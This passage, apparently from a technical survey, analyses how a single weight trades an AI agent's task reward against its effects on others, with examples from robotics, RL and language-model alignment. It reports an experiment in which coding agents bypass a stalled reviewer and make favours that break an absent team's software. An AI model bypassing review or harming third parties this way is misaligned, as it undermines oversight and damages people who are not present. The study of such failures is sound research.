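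The two criteria always agree for a weighted sum, because the expected value of t + λs is E[t] + λE[s], but they can disagree for any other kind of utility. Suppose u is the minimum of t and s. The altered middle route is worth 4 on both criteria. A fair coin toss between the short and long routes is worth 5 on the average-run criterion but 0 on the single-run criterion, for the same reason as in the example of Ann and Ben.

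The single-run criterion is therefore a separate source of gaps, which persist even when the agent may randomise. The coin toss and a route that reliably delivers (5, 5) have the same weighted sum at every λ, so a designer who wants the reliable route cannot express that preference through λ.

Non-linear utilities also make learning harder. Suppose an agent has received (5, 0) in the first half of a trip and can add either (5, 0) or (0, 5) in the second. To maximise the minimum, it should choose (0, 5), but if it had received (0, 5) in the first half, it should choose (5, 0). The right action depends on the rewards so far, so the agent has to remember them. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning Based on Decomposition* (2023) shows on Deep Sea Treasure that an agent that remembers them can learn compromises that no weight selects.

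The average-run criterion creates another difficulty, which Ding and colleagues study in a small game called Space Traders. A ship flies to another planet and back, and each leg offers three options that trade speed against the risk of losing the ship. The goal is to find the fastest policy that gets home at least 88% of the time. The best of the nine deterministic policies takes the direct option out and the indirect one home, but a standard learner settled on it in only 1 of 20 attempts. The acceptable risk on the way home depends on how often ships are lost on the way out, but the learner's state at the second planet is the same whichever outbound option it took.

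Explicitly penalising each loss of the ship and shrinking the learning rate over time raised the success rate to 20 out of 20. The same changes failed when Ding and colleagues added an extra stop to the outward journey.

### Whether a coin toss is good enough

One response to these gaps is that nobody should want the hidden outcomes, because for any outcome below the hull's frontier, some mixture of supported policies does better on average. Tossing a fair coin between the short and long routes averages (5, 5), which is better than (4, 4) for both the task and the children. In Deep Sea Treasure, a submarine that goes for the treasure of 124 in 13 runs out of 18, and for the nearest treasure in the rest, averages 14 steps and a treasure of 89.8, while the hidden 14-step policy always brings back 50. Hayes and colleagues conclude that, if randomising is allowed and only averages matter, the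 policies found with weights are enough to build an optimal mixture for any utility that increases with both returns.

The reply is that no single run produces (5, 5), because in each run either the delivery earns nothing or the children do not benefit. Sparing one child on Tuesday does not compensate a different child who had to scatter on Monday.

This reply is weaker when the same people face the robot many times and the harm is minor. Over 100 deliveries past the same children, there is a 98% chance that the coin gives them a daily average of at least 4, the amount they would get from the middle route. The reply is much stronger when the robot makes only one delivery, or when the harm is an injury that no later run can undo.

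The better choice also depends on what the numbers measure. If they already reflect how people feel about risk, a half chance of 10 is better for the children than a certain 4, and they would choose the coin toss beforehand. If the numbers count something like minutes of undisturbed play, even mildly risk-averse children may prefer the certain 4. For example, if x minutes are worth x to the power a, where a = 1 means no risk aversion, the certain 4 is better whenever a is below about 0.76.

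Banning randomisation only partly answers the complaint on behalf of the harmed child, because a deterministic policy can also leave harm to chance. Suppose the robot always takes another route, past a park where children play on half of all days. Whether anyone suffers on a given day still depends on chance, and the harmless days still offset the harmful ones in the expected social return. Someone who rejects the coin toss for the child's sake should therefore reject any weighted sum of average returns and judge each run separately.

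Deterministic behaviour has other advantages. Parents can plan around a robot if they know which route it will take. After an accident, an operator can explain a rule more easily than a random draw, and investigators can reproduce what happened. Testing is also easier, because an action that an agent takes 1% of the time has a 37% chance of never appearing in 100 tests.

Hayes and colleagues add two examples. Patients would probably object if a system chose their medicines at random, and nobody should accept a dam policy that has some chance of opening the gates and flooding a town. The medical example is a real objection to randomising, although patients consent to it in clinical trials when doctors don't know which treatment is better. The dam example is mainly an objection to flooding the town, since a policy that always opened the gates would be worse.

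The robot can also mix routes predictably, by taking the short route on odd days and the long route on even days. This also averages (5, 5) over time, and parents can keep their children away from the playground on odd days. An operator who uses random draws can record them, which partly meets the demand for accountability. But a fixed schedule doesn't help a child who is there only on odd days, and it can't help with a single delivery. A designer who wants the middle route in those cases has to give up the fixed weight, for example by telling the robot to maximise its task return among routes with a social return of at least 4.

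## How behaviour changes as the weight is turned

Even when some weight makes an outcome optimal, a designer can have trouble reaching it by adjusting the weight. In the two-state example, where the threshold weights are 1 and 5, an agent allowed to randomise stays at (6.5, 8) as λ falls from 4.9 to 1.1, but jumps to (12.5, 2) once λ drops below 1.

### Corners, jumps and ties

Suppose the designer wants (10, 4.5), which lies on the edge between those two corners. This outcome is optimal only at λ = 1, where it ties with every other point on the edge. Lu and colleagues point out that a tiny error in the weight sends the agent to a corner, and that even the exact weight gives an arbitrary point on the edge.

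Errors in the agent's estimates have the same effect as errors in the weight. The social reward for action a₀ in state s₀ is 5. If the agent estimates it at 5.05, the first threshold moves from 1 to about 0.988, and an agent with λ = 0.99 chooses the wrong corner. Estimates fluctuate throughout training, so when the weight is near a threshold, the corner the agent estimates to be best keeps changing. Lu and colleagues trained a neural network to predict the best returns in this example for every weight. Its predictions fluctuated near the corners, and it wrongly predicted a gradual transition between two of them.

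How much this matters depends on how long the edges are. If a frontier has hundreds of short edges, each jump is small and the agent's behaviour seems to change smoothly, but with a few long edges λ works more like a switch. In the simultaneous version of Craft World, for example, one policy was best for every λ from 1/90 to 1.

### Evenly spaced weights

A smooth frontier has no jumps, but outcomes can still bunch together when the weights are evenly spaced. Das and Dennis (1997), in *A Closer Look at Drawbacks of Minimizing Weighted Sums of Objectives*, trace this to the link between the weight and the slope of the frontier. The agent chooses the outcome where the slope matches λ, so evenly spaced weights give outcomes with evenly spaced slopes, which may be very unevenly spaced along the frontier.

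For example, suppose that gaining x units of social return means giving up 0.9x + 0.01x² units of task return. The frontier then runs from (10, 0) to (0, 10) and is almost straight. The rate at which the agent gives up task return for more social return rises from 0.9 to 1.1 along the frontier, so the agent stays at (10, 0) for any λ below 0.9 and moves to (0, 10) for any λ above 1.1. A designer who tries 11 evenly spaced values of w from 0 to 1 gets (10, 0) five times, (0, 10) five times and (5.25, 5) once. To raise the social return one unit at a time, the designer would have to raise λ from 0.9 to 1.1 in steps of 0.02.

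*SURF* (Jiang, Huang and Chen, 2026) defines traversal speed as the distance the outcome moves per unit change in the weight. The speed is high where the frontier is nearly straight and low where it bends sharply. A designer who knows the speed at every weight can add it up to find how far along the frontier each weight leads, then pick the weights that divide the frontier into equal lengths.

Designers usually don't know in advance how fast the outcome will move along the frontier as the weight changes. The SURF algorithm therefore trains agents at a few weights, measures the distances between neighbouring outcomes, adjusts the weights to even out the gaps, and repeats. Jiang and colleagues prove that, under smoothness conditions, the error in the estimated map from weights to positions shrinks quickly to a floor, which falls with the square of the number of weights. In their experiments,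 including those with language models, SURF's outcomes covered the frontier more evenly than those of competing methods. The method can't help when the frontier is a polygon, because the outcome stays the same at almost every weight and jumps at the thresholds. It also has to train several agents before the designer knows what any value of λ will do.

### Where gradient descent comes to rest

So far, the agent has always found the highest weighted sum. Neural networks learn by gradient descent, which changes the parameters in small steps, each in the direction that improves the score fastest. Gradient descent can stop at a point that is better than those nearby, even if a better one exists farther away.

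Degrave and Korshunova (2021), in *Why are machine learning algorithms hard to tune?*, trained two models with the same pair of losses and the same optimiser, varying only how the models' parameters affected their output. The first model's frontier bulged outwards, and changing the weight moved the solution smoothly along it. The second model's frontier bent inwards, and training always ended up minimising only one of the two losses. The weight affected only which starting points led to which loss being minimised.

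A model with one parameter shows how this happens. The parameter is an angle θ between 0° and 90°, and the outcome is (10 − 10 sin θ, 10 − 10 cos θ). The frontier runs from (10, 0) at 0° to (0, 10) at 90° and bends inwards, passing through (2.9, 2.9) at 45°. The weighted sum is lowest at the angle whose tangent is 1/λ and rises on both sides, so training moves θ away from that angle to 0° or 90°, depending on which side it starts. This angle is 45° at λ = 1 and about 27° at λ = 2.

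This can also make raising λ appear to lower the social return. A model that starts at 50° with λ = 1 ends at a social return of 10. If the designer raises λ to 2 and retrains from a new random start at 20°, the social return is 0. The theorem that raising λ never lowers the social return still holds, because it only covers agents that find the maximum or come close to it, and the second run ended with a score of 10 when 20 was available.

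Degrave and Korshunova add that researchers rarely plot the two losses against each other during training. Someone who looks only at the total may conclude that the weight is "sensitive" and needs more tuning, even though tuning can't find a compromise. They also warn that it isn't enough for the losses to be convex in the model's output, because the frontier's shape depends on what the parameters can produce. In a follow-up post, they recommend limiting one loss and minimising the other.

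### Adding a term that rewards randomness

For jumps and ties on a polygon, Lu and colleagues propose changing the reward. At each step the agent receives, for both objectives,

original reward + α · f(action probabilities in the current state)

where α is a positive number and f is strongly concave, which means that averaging two different sets of probabilities always gives a higher f than the average of their two values. Lu and colleagues mostly use entropy, −Σ p log p, which is zero when the agent always takes the same action and highest when all actions are equally likely.

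This breaks the ties because two different policies can no longer share the top score. If they did, the agent could average their action probabilities in a state where they differ and score higher than both. Lu and colleagues prove that each pair of positive weights then gives exactly one pair of returns, and that these returns change continuously with the weights and cover the whole frontier of the altered problem.

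The two-state example is easy to solve with entropy because the actions there don't affect the next state. With weights w and 1 − w, let d be the weighted reward of a₀ minus that of a₁. The agent takes a₀ with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−d/α))

In s₀, d = 4 − 8w, and in s₁, d = 6w − 1. The table shows the resulting task and social returns, excluding the entropy bonus.

| λ | Without entropy | With entropy, α = 0.5 |
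|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | (12.5, 2) | (12.1, 2.4) |
| 0.8 | (12.5, 2) | (10.7, 3.8) |
| 1 | Anywhere on the edge | (9.5, 5.0) |
| 1.25 | (6.5, 8) | (8.2, 6.3) |
| 2 | (6.5, 8) | (6.6, 7.7) |

At λ = 0.9 the agent gets (10.1, 4.4), very close to the (10, 4.5) that the designer wanted and could not select before.

The drawback is that the agent now maximises a slightly different objective. At λ = 2 its task return is 6.6, and a frontier policy with the same task return would have about 0.24 more social return. The agent falls short because it still takes the worse action in s₁ 12% of the time. A larger α widens this gap and also makes λ less effective at changing the agent's behaviour. With α = 5, raising λ from 0.5 to 2 only moves the agent from (9.0, 4.8) to (8.0, 5.6). A very small α brings back the jumps. With α = 0.1, the probability of a₀ in s₀ goes from 1% to 99% as λ rises from 0.8 to 1.25.

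Lu and colleagues built this idea into an algorithm, CAPQL (concave-augmented Pareto Q-learning), which trains a single network that takes the weights as an input. They tested it on four simulated robots, with separate rewards for components such as speed and energy use that designers normally add together. CAPQL learned faster and scored higher than two earlier weighted-sum methods, and its results varied much less between training runs than the strongest alternative's. On one robot they also varied α from 0.02 to 0.8. Larger values made training faster and steadier, but final performance dropped at 0.8.

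These results show that the smoother problem is easier to learn. They are weaker evidence about how well the weight steers behaviour, because the experiments measured average weighted return over random weights that were all fairly close to equal. *A Single Deep Preference-Conditioned Policy for Learning Pareto Coverage Sets* (Kubo, Nakanishi and Ishii, 2026) argues that the entropy term biases which parts of the frontier CAPQL covers. It replaces the weighted sum with a smooth non-linear score, which gives a unique outcome for each weight and makes that outcome change continuously with the weight, without altering the rewards.

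### The same smoothing in language models

Developers of language models already use a term of this kind. They usually start from a reference model π_ref and train a new model π to earn more reward, with a penalty for moving too far from the reference. The penalty is β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

KL(π‖π_ref) = Σ π(y) log(π(y)/π_ref(y))

where the sum runs over all possible responses y to a prompt. The divergence is zero if the two models give every response the same probability, and positive otherwise. With a task reward and a social reward for each response, the developer maximises

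Σ π(y) [r_task(y) + λ r_social(y)] − β KL(π‖π_ref)

To solve this, write r(y) for the combined reward in the square bracket and define a new distribution

π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r(y) = β log(π*(y)/π_ref(y)) + β log Z. Substituting this into the objective cancels π_ref and leaves

β log Z − β KL(π‖π*)

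The first term doesn't depend on π. The second is at most zero, and it is zero only if π = π*. So for every λ there is exactly one best model, and it chooses each response with a probability proportional to

π_ref(y) · exp((r_task(y) + λ r_social(y))/β)

Every probability changes smoothly with λ because λ appears only inside the exponential. Differentiating shows that the average social reward increases with λ at a rate equal to the variance of the social reward across the model's responses, divided by β. A small β therefore makes the change steep, and as β approaches zero the change becomes a jump.

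Suppose a model can give three responses, worth (10, 0), (4, 4) and (0, 10), and the reference model finds them equally likely. At λ = 1 their combined rewards are 10, 8 and 10. With β = 4, their probabilities are proportional to exp(2.5), exp(2) and exp(2.5), which gives about 0.38, 0.23 and 0.38. Each of the two rewards then averages 10 × 0.38 + 4 × 0.23, or about 4.8.

| λ | No KL penalty | KL penalty with β = 4 |
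|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | (10, 0) | (6.9, 2.6) |
| 0.9 | (10, 0) | (5.2, 4.3) |
| 1 | Any mixture of the two extremes | (4.8, 4.8) |
| 1.1 | (0, 10) | (4.3, 5.3) |
| 2 | (0, 10) | (1.1, 8.7) |

Staying near the reference model keeps the averages at λ = 1 slightly below the (5, 5) that an even mixture of the extremes would give.

The earlier guarantee that raising λ can never raise the task return assumes there is no KL penalty. With a penalty, the guarantee applies only to the task return minus the penalty. If responses that are good for the user also tend to be good for other people, raising λ improves both the average task return and the average effect on others, because it in effect lets the model move further from the reference.

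The same smoothness holds for agents that take many steps. Jiang and colleagues show that adding a KL penalty makes the problem strongly convex in the occupancy measures if the agent visits every state often enough. Each weight then has one solution, which moves continuously as the weight changes.

### Does a language model's frontier bend inwards?

*AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026) repeats the common objection that weighted rewards for language models cannot recover policies where the frontier is not convex. *One Model for All* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2026) makes the same objection to training with fixed weights.

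If the model can choose any distribution over responses, there is no such region for average rewards, because the achievable set is convex, as it is for other agents that can randomise. Subtracting the KL penalty from each return doesn't create such a region either, because the divergence of a mixture is never more than the average of the divergences of its parts.

Weighted training can still fail in other ways. A real model has limited parameters, shared across all prompts, so it may be unable to produce the distribution that the formula gives. Gradient descent may stop short of the best model. The developer may also care about each response rather than the average. In the three-response example, the compromise worth (4, 4) has a probability of at most 24% at any λ, even though the reference model gave it 33%. A developer who wants every user to get a compromise won't be satisfied with averages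 of (4.8, 4.8).

A model that is too small could have a frontier with real gaps, but showing this requires evidence about that model. In a small experiment by He and colleagues, an agent could fish or gather wood. They trained it with nine different weights, and one of the two rewards usually dominated. This doesn't show that the frontier bends inward, since a long straight edge between two corners would produce the same pattern.

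Fixed weights did better in their language-model experiments. They trained separate models with five different weights for each of two pairs of rewards, humour against helpfulness and harmlessness against helpfulness. In both pairs, the balance of rewards followed the order of the weights perfectly. Their own method trains one model that takes the desired balance as an input. Its outcomes were more spread out and dominated a larger area, 14.2 compared with 6.8 for the first pair and 10.2 compared with 9.0 for the second. Part of that advantage may come from having 11 settings instead of five, because extra outcomes can enlarge the area but never shrink it.

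### When one objective improves and another gets worse

Training can also hurt an objective that has a positive weight. Lu and Jiang (2026), in *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*, trained small language models to answer maths problems correctly, concisely and clearly. They define interference as one objective falling well below its peak while another improves. This happened in 19 of 30 runs, and the objective that fell was always accuracy.

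The problem also arose when the weights were adjusted during training, as they were in several of the nine existing methods tested. It depended much more on the model than on the method, since 18 of the 19 cases involved two models from the Qwen2.5 family. On a newer Qwen3 model, only the plain weighted sum caused interference, and most of the other methods improved all three objectives.

Reinforcement learning can be unstable even with one objective, so Lu and Jiang also trained one of the Qwen2.5 models on accuracy alone. It finished at 53.5% accuracy, compared with 35.9% when trained on a plain weighted sum of all three objectives. Early on, the two versions were at 51% and 47%, so most of the gap opened later.

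Some of the decline may follow from the weights, since a model that loses some accuracy but gains more in clarity and brevity has a higher total. But models with the same score at the same λ can behave very differently depending on when training stops, which makes it hard to treat λ as a setting for behaviour. The decline went further on other tasks. On a summarisation task, the summaries shrank from 44 tokens (words or pieces of words) to about 4, and their coverage of the source text fell from 0.241 to 0.054.

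Lu and Jiang use the exponential formula for one small training step to explain when an objective will suffer. The average of a reward rises if its covariance with the combined score is positive, meaning that responses with a high combined score also tend to have a high value of that reward, and falls if the covariance is negative.

In the three-response example, both averages start at 4.67 under the reference model. At λ = 1, the task reward's covariance with the combined score is 0.44, and the average task reward rises slightly, to 4.77. At λ = 2, the covariance is −16, and the average task reward falls to 1.12. The sign of the covariance can also change during training as the model's responses change.

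The rule did not predict the fall in maths accuracy, which dropped from its peak even though the covariance was negative for almost none of the training prompts. Lu and Jiang suggest that training may also stall near solutions that favour the easy objectives, more so in some models than in others. Their remedy changes the developer's initial weights, raising an objective's weight whenever its covariance falls below a target. With the highest target they tried, the weight on accuracy reached 74% of the total and final accuracy rose from 35.8% to 43.5%, while the score for conciseness fell from 0.96 to 0.86.

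Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives*, look at individual training steps. Suppose a model has two parameters. The task improves fastest in the direction (4, 0), and the social objective improves fastest in the direction (−1, 1). With equal weights, training follows their sum, (3, 1). To first order, this step changes the social objective by 3 × (−1) + 1 × 1 = −2, so the social objective gets worse. A step in the direction (1, 2) would improve both.

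Their method adjusts each step towards a direction that helps whichever objective would otherwise do worst. It limits the correction according to the developer's weights, because an unlimited correction can favour an objective the developer considers unimportant. On summarisation and safety tasks with three families of language models, it produced better trade-offs than earlier methods that also learn directly from pairs of preferred and rejected responses.

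The correction changes the path of training more than the points where it can stop. Chen and colleagues prove that any point the method converges to is also a stationary point of the original weighted loss, where the ordinary weighted gradient is zero. The correction may help training reach a better stationary point, but it doesn't make new trade-offs available.

### A penalty written into the prompt

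All these methods change the model's parameters, but a developer can instead describe the trade-off in the prompt and leave the model to act on it. *The Helpful Agent Problem* (Choudhury, Sarker and Zilberstein, 2026) tests this with pairs of GPT-6-Luna agents working on shared code. Each agent has its own task and files. If one agent needs a change to the other's file, it is supposed to ask a reviewer, but the reviewer has stopped responding. The file's owner can make the change as a favour, which bypasses the review.

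In these tasks, the obvious way to do the favour breaks software belonging to a third team that isn't present. A more careful change would help the colleague without harming anyone. For example, one agent needed a larger page size, and the agent helping it raised the limit for every team from 100 to 1,000. The careful solution was to add a separate setting for the first agent.

Choudhury and colleagues applied the penalty without training. In the ordinary prompt, they promised an agent 10 points for each test its own work passed. In the new prompt, they added that everyone would lose 10 points for each test an absent team's software failed. The agents also saw a record of the penalties so far before every task.

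| | No penalty | With penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks with a favour | 77.5% | 70.5% |
| Favours that harmed an absent team | 43.9% | 24.1% |
| Requesting agent's tests passed | 77.5% | 70.5% |
| Owner's tests passed | 99.0% | 98.5% |

Each column covers 200 tasks, so the number of harmful favours fell from 68 to 34, while the number of harmless ones rose from 87 to 107. The agents became somewhat less helpful, but more often they found a safer way to help. In the page-size task, for example, they switched to a separate setting. In another task, an owner who had previously made a harmless change only endorsed it in words, and the colleague kept asking the absent reviewer.

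The improvement cannot all be credited to the weight on harm, because the record of penalties also told the agents that their earlier changes had broken something. When Choudhury and colleagues gave agents reports of the failures without any penalty, harm fell by a similar amount, to 25.5% of favours, and the agents did favours on 82.5% of tasks. When the reports also identified the exact change responsible, harm fell to 20.7% of favours, and the agents did favours on 87% of tasks.

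The agents also did not strictly maximise the score in the prompt. An owner earns nothing for a favour and risks losing points if it goes wrong, so an agent that maximised only its score would not do one, yet the owners did favours on most tasks. The 10-point penalty looks like λ = 1, since one failed test for others cancels one passed test of the agent's own, but the theorems about λ don't cover an agent that treats the score as one consideration among several. Choudhury and colleagues tried only one size of penalty, so the experiment can't show whether doubling it would have reduced the harm further or mainly stopped the agents from helping.

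## What the weight means and when its meaning changes

λ is the most task return that the agent will give up for one more unit of social return. How much harm the agent does also depends on how much task return it would lose by avoiding that harm. If the loss is large, even an agent with a high λ may do a lot of harm, and if the loss is small, an agent with a low λ may do none.

### One price, two towns

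Suppose a robot with λ = 2 works in two towns. In each town it can take a shortcut that disturbs people or a detour that disturbs nobody.

| | Harm from the shortcut | Task return lost on the detour | Most the robot will give up | Harm it does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First town | 10 | 15 | 20 | 0 |
| Second town | 100 | 250 | 200 | 100 |

To avoid a unit of harm, the robot must give up 1.5 units of task return in the first town and 2.5 in the second, so it takes the detour in the first town and the shortcut in the second. Someone who had watched it only in the first town might conclude that it was harmless. To guarantee that harm stays within a set amount, the designer has to limit the harm directly and let the task return given up per unit of harm avoided vary between towns.

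Chen, Mohorčič and colleagues (2026), in *Should Service Requirements Be Scalarized or Constrained When Minimizing Costs?*, found the same effect in simulated office buildings. Their controller adjusts the heating and ventilation every five minutes. It minimises predicted energy use and carbon emissions, plus a penalty of w for every degree a room's temperature is outside its comfort band. They express w in watts per degree, so at w = 3,000 the controller will use up to 3,000 watts to bring a room one degree closer to the band. The table shows the average loss of comfort per step, in thousandths of a point of the overall score.

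| Weight w | 30 training scenarios | 48 new buildings |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.16 | 0.59 |
| 10,000 | 0.16 | 1.10 |
| 3,000 | 1.04 | 44.75 |
| 1,000 | 137.5 | 629.0 |

At w = 3,000, the occupants of the new buildings lost 43 times as much comfort as those in the training scenarios. The power needed to keep a room comfortable depends on the building and the climate, and wherever a degree takes more than 3,000 watts, the controller lets the temperature drift. The best weight in training was 10,000, but in the new buildings that weight scored 3.9% worse overall than a controller that treats comfort as a strict requirement. The gap was 11.6% in Phoenix and zero in Atlanta, Denver and Singapore.

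Some designers use λ to mean something other than how much effects on others matter relative to the task reward. Lindner and colleagues mention that it may convert between units, express how strongly the designer suspects that the task reward is wrong, or stand in for an implied limit on side effects. How λ should be adjusted depends on which of these the designer means. If a robot moves to a new task whose reward nobody has tested, a designer who uses λ to express distrust of the reward should raise λ, while one who uses it to express the value of an hour of undisturbed play should leave it unchanged.

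### The units of harm

A price means little without its units. For any positive number c,

T + λS = T + (λ/c) × (cS)

so a designer who multiplies the social measure by c has to divide λ by c to keep the same behaviour. If λ is 0.5 when the robot's disturbance is in minutes, the equivalent λ is 30 when it is in hours. Multiplying the task reward by c has the opposite effect and multiplies the equivalent λ by c. *Global Optimality for Constrained Exploration via Penalty Regularization* (2026) reports an experiment of this kind, in which lowering the cost of falling into a hole meant that the agent needed a larger penalty coefficient to behave similarly. Two agents with λ = 1 may therefore differ greatly in how considerate they are.

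Training software can also change the units without the developer noticing. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common method for training language models, samples several responses to the same prompt and scores each by how many standard deviations its reward lies above or below the group's average. With two rewards, the developer can either add them and standardise the total, or standardise each one and add the results.

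Adding the rewards before standardising keeps λ as an exchange rate between their original units, but the reward that varies more has more influence on training. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues, 2026) shows that each standardised reward then has an effective weight equal to its stated weight times its own standard deviation, divided by the standard deviation of the total. The paper recommends standardising each reward before adding, which made models keep to set limits more reliably in a gridworld, a driving benchmark and maths problems.

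Standardising first makes λ a price in standard deviations. One unit of social reward is then worth

λ × (standard deviation of task reward) / (standard deviation of social reward)

units of task reward. Suppose λ = 1, the task reward has a standard deviation of 1, and a response has a social reward of −1 if it is harmful and 0 if it is not. If 50 of 100 responses are harmful, the social reward has a standard deviation of 0.5, so avoiding a harmful response is worth 2 units of task reward. If training reduces the number to 1 in 100, the standard deviation falls to about 0.1 and the price rises to about 10. The developer may welcome a higher price for rare harms, but λ has stayed at 1 throughout.

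*GDPO* (2026), which also standardises each reward separately, reports that when one objective is much easier than the others, models often concentrate on it whatever the weights. Developers then have to make the differences between weights very large, so the weights reflect how hard each objective is to learn as well as how much it matters.

### Adding up different people

The social return often combines several people's rewards, and these have no natural common unit. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues acknowledge that different agents may gain rewards at very different scales, and call this a classic philosophical problem. If we multiply all of Ann's rewards by 10, her best policy stays the same, so we can't learn the right scale from her choices. But an agent that adds her rewards to other people's now gives her ten times as much weight.

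For example, suppose one route reduces Ann's reward by 3 units and another reduces Ben's by 4. The agent takes the route that disturbs Ann. If the designer had recorded Ann's rewards in units half the size, her loss would be 6 and the agent would disturb Ben instead, although neither person's situation would have changed.

Separate caring coefficients could correct for this, but Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues warn that appropriate values may be hard to find. *Interpersonally Comparable Utility* (2026) treats people's utilities as comparable when they can all be expressed in a common unit. It shows that the most widely studied ways of aggregating people's preferences under risk all amount to adding up utilities, and differ only in the unit they implicitly choose.

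One common choice is to rescale each person's rewards so that their worst outcome is 0 and their best is 1. Someone who might lose a garden then has the same range as someone who might lose a minute, so the agent would treat the two losses as equal. Money is another option, but a poor person may offer less than a rich one to avoid the same injury, and according to the paper, even some standard money measures lack a common underlying unit. The designer has to choose a common scale before λ has a definite meaning.

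### When the measure of harm is wrong

A designer can correct the wrong unit by changing λ, but this doesn't help if the measure ranks outcomes wrongly. Lindner and colleagues describe a chemical plant whose controller earns reward for production and loses reward for each kilogram of waste, whether or not the waste is toxic. Suppose it has three options:

| | Production | Waste | Actual harm | Controller's score |
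|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaction A | 10 | 2, toxic | 20 | 10 − 2λ |
| Reaction B | 10 | 5, harmless | 0 | 10 − 5λ |
| Plant off | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The controller runs reaction A when λ is between 0 and 5 and switches the plant off when λ is above 5. No positive λ makes it run reaction B, which is just as productive as A and harms nobody. The theorem that positive weights select only Pareto-optimal policies still holds, but it applies to production and measured waste. In terms of production and actual harm, reaction B dominates both options the controller chooses.

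Lindner and colleagues also warn against the common practice of starting with a high λ and reducing it until the agent does something useful. The agent can jump straight from inaction to unsafe behaviour. When a designer lowers λ from 6 to 4 in the plant example, the plant goes from producing nothing to producing toxic waste.

If the measure is only slightly wrong, we can bound the damage. Suppose the measured social return S′ is within δ of the actual social return S for every policy, and π maximises T + λS′ for some positive λ. If another policy ρ has at least as much task return as π, it can't have more measured social return, because it would then have a higher score. So

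S(ρ) ≤ S′(ρ) + δ ≤ S′(π) + δ ≤ S(π) + 2δ

The agent therefore misses at most 2δ of social return that it could have had without losing task return. Only a better measure can shrink this bound; raising λ does not. In the plant, δ is 18, so the bound is 36. The controller that runs reaction A misses 20, which is the most possible in this example.

### When other people adapt

The theorems about λ also assume that everyone else follows a fixed policy. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, points out that a learner among other agents faces a Markov decision process if those agents' behaviour is stationary, but not if they are learning too. If people respond to the agent, the result is an equilibrium, in which everyone does the best they can given what the others do. An equilibrium need not be Pareto-optimal, even if some participants are considerate.

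Suppose 50 self-driving cars and 50 human drivers have to cross a city. All of them can use the main road, where the journey takes one minute for every five cars on it. The human drivers also have a side road that always takes 10 minutes, and the self-driving cars have a different one that always takes 19 minutes.

If the self-driving cars are selfish, they all take the main road, which then takes 10 minutes. The human drivers take their side road, so everyone's journey takes 10 minutes. If each self-driving car instead has λ = 1, it counts the delay it causes other cars as if it were its own. With 50 cars on the main road, one more car adds a fifth of a minute to 50 journeys, or 10 minutes in total. Adding the car's own 10-minute journey brings the total to 20, so the self-driving cars prefer the 19-minute road. The human drivers then move onto the main road until it takes 10 minutes again.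 They save no time, and every self-driving car's journey takes 9 minutes longer.

The average journey now takes 14.5 minutes instead of 10, so λ = 1 has done worse than λ = 0. *Partial Altruism is Worse than Complete Selfishness in Nonatomic Congestion Games* (Brown, 2020) proves that, for a class of simple road networks where delays grow linearly with traffic, adding altruistic cars can raise total travel time to at most 1.5 times its all-selfish level. The worst case occurs when exactly half of the traffic is altruistic, and the possible harm disappears as the share approaches 0 or 1.

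These are worst cases, and Brown cites earlier work showing that altruism never increases congestion if the roads run in parallel and every car may use any of them. Hill and Brown (2024), in *Altruism Improves Congestion in Series-Parallel Nonatomic Congestion Games*, look for general conditions that guarantee an improvement. The effect of λ on other people therefore depends on how many other agents share it and which alternatives they each have.

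If all agents share the same weight, we can ask how high it has to be before they cooperate. Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, let each of n agents keep a share s of its own reward and divide the rest equally among the others. Agent i then receives

s × (own reward) + (1 − s)/(n − 1) × (sum of the others' rewards)

The self-interest level is the largest s at which every agent does better by cooperating than by defecting. It lies between 1/n, where all agents maximise the group's total reward, and 1, where they keep everything. Dividing by s turns this into a weighted sum with

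λ = (1 − s) / (s(n − 1))

Willis and colleagues estimated this level for groups of seven agents in Clean Up, the river-cleaning game that Mohamed and colleagues also used, and in Commons Harvest, where apples grow back only if the agents leave some on the trees. They first trained the agents to be selfish, then lowered s in steps until the group earned about as much as it did at the best setting.

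| Game | Self-interest level | λ on the sum of the others' rewards | λ on their average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commons Harvest | 0.29 to 0.33 | 0.33 to 0.4 | 2 to 2.4 |
| Clean Up | 0.25 to 0.29 | 0.4 to 0.5 | 2.4 to 3 |

Raising λ on the sum from 0.33 to 0.4 increased the group's reward in Commons Harvest from 295 to 540. The evidence from Clean Up is weaker, because the gain from 4,173 to 4,613 was about as large as the usual variation between training runs, and there were only five runs. In a third game, sharing rewards slightly reduced the group's total, because selfish agents already had a good incentive to cooperate.

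Both λ and the agents' history mattered. When Willis and colleagues started from agents that had only played alone, a somewhat lower λ also produced cooperation, but more slowly. They recommend the stricter value because it lets groups escape selfish habits.

An older measure gives a more pessimistic answer for a similar problem. Apt and Schäfer (2011), in *Selfishness Level of Strategic Games*, ask what fraction α of the group's total payoff each player must receive, on top of its own payoff, for the best group outcome to be an equilibrium. Each player then weights its own payoff by 1 + α and everyone else's by α, so λ = α/(1 + α). In their model of the tragedy of the commons, no finite α is enough, so no λ below 1 is either. This doesn't conflict with the results of Willis and colleagues, who compare the rewards of trained agents, whereas Apt and Schäfer require the exact optimum.

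### Rules that a valuable task can outweigh

Even with correct units and nobody adapting, a fixed price has a consequence that many people find unacceptable. Brennan and colleagues study an agent that chooses between a task action and a conduct action, such as sending a document or withholding it because the recipient has no right to see it. The task stakes u_T measure how much the task gains from sending it, and the conduct stakes u_C measure how much the rule favours withholding it. The fixed linear policy sends the document with probability

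1 / (1 + exp(−(θ_T u_T − θ_C u_C)))

where θ_T and θ_C are weights that stay the same in every situation. If θ_T is positive, this probability rises with the task stakes and approaches 1, however high the conduct stakes are. Brennan and colleagues say that such a policy "can be bought". It sends the document more often than not once u_T exceeds (θ_C/θ_T)u_C. The ratio θ_C/θ_T is λ, so this is the same exchange rate as before.

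To judge whether this is a mistake, they compare policies by how fast a population of copies of the agent would grow. In each generation, people reward one of the two actions. Copies that chose it multiply, and the rest disappear. The model assumes that:

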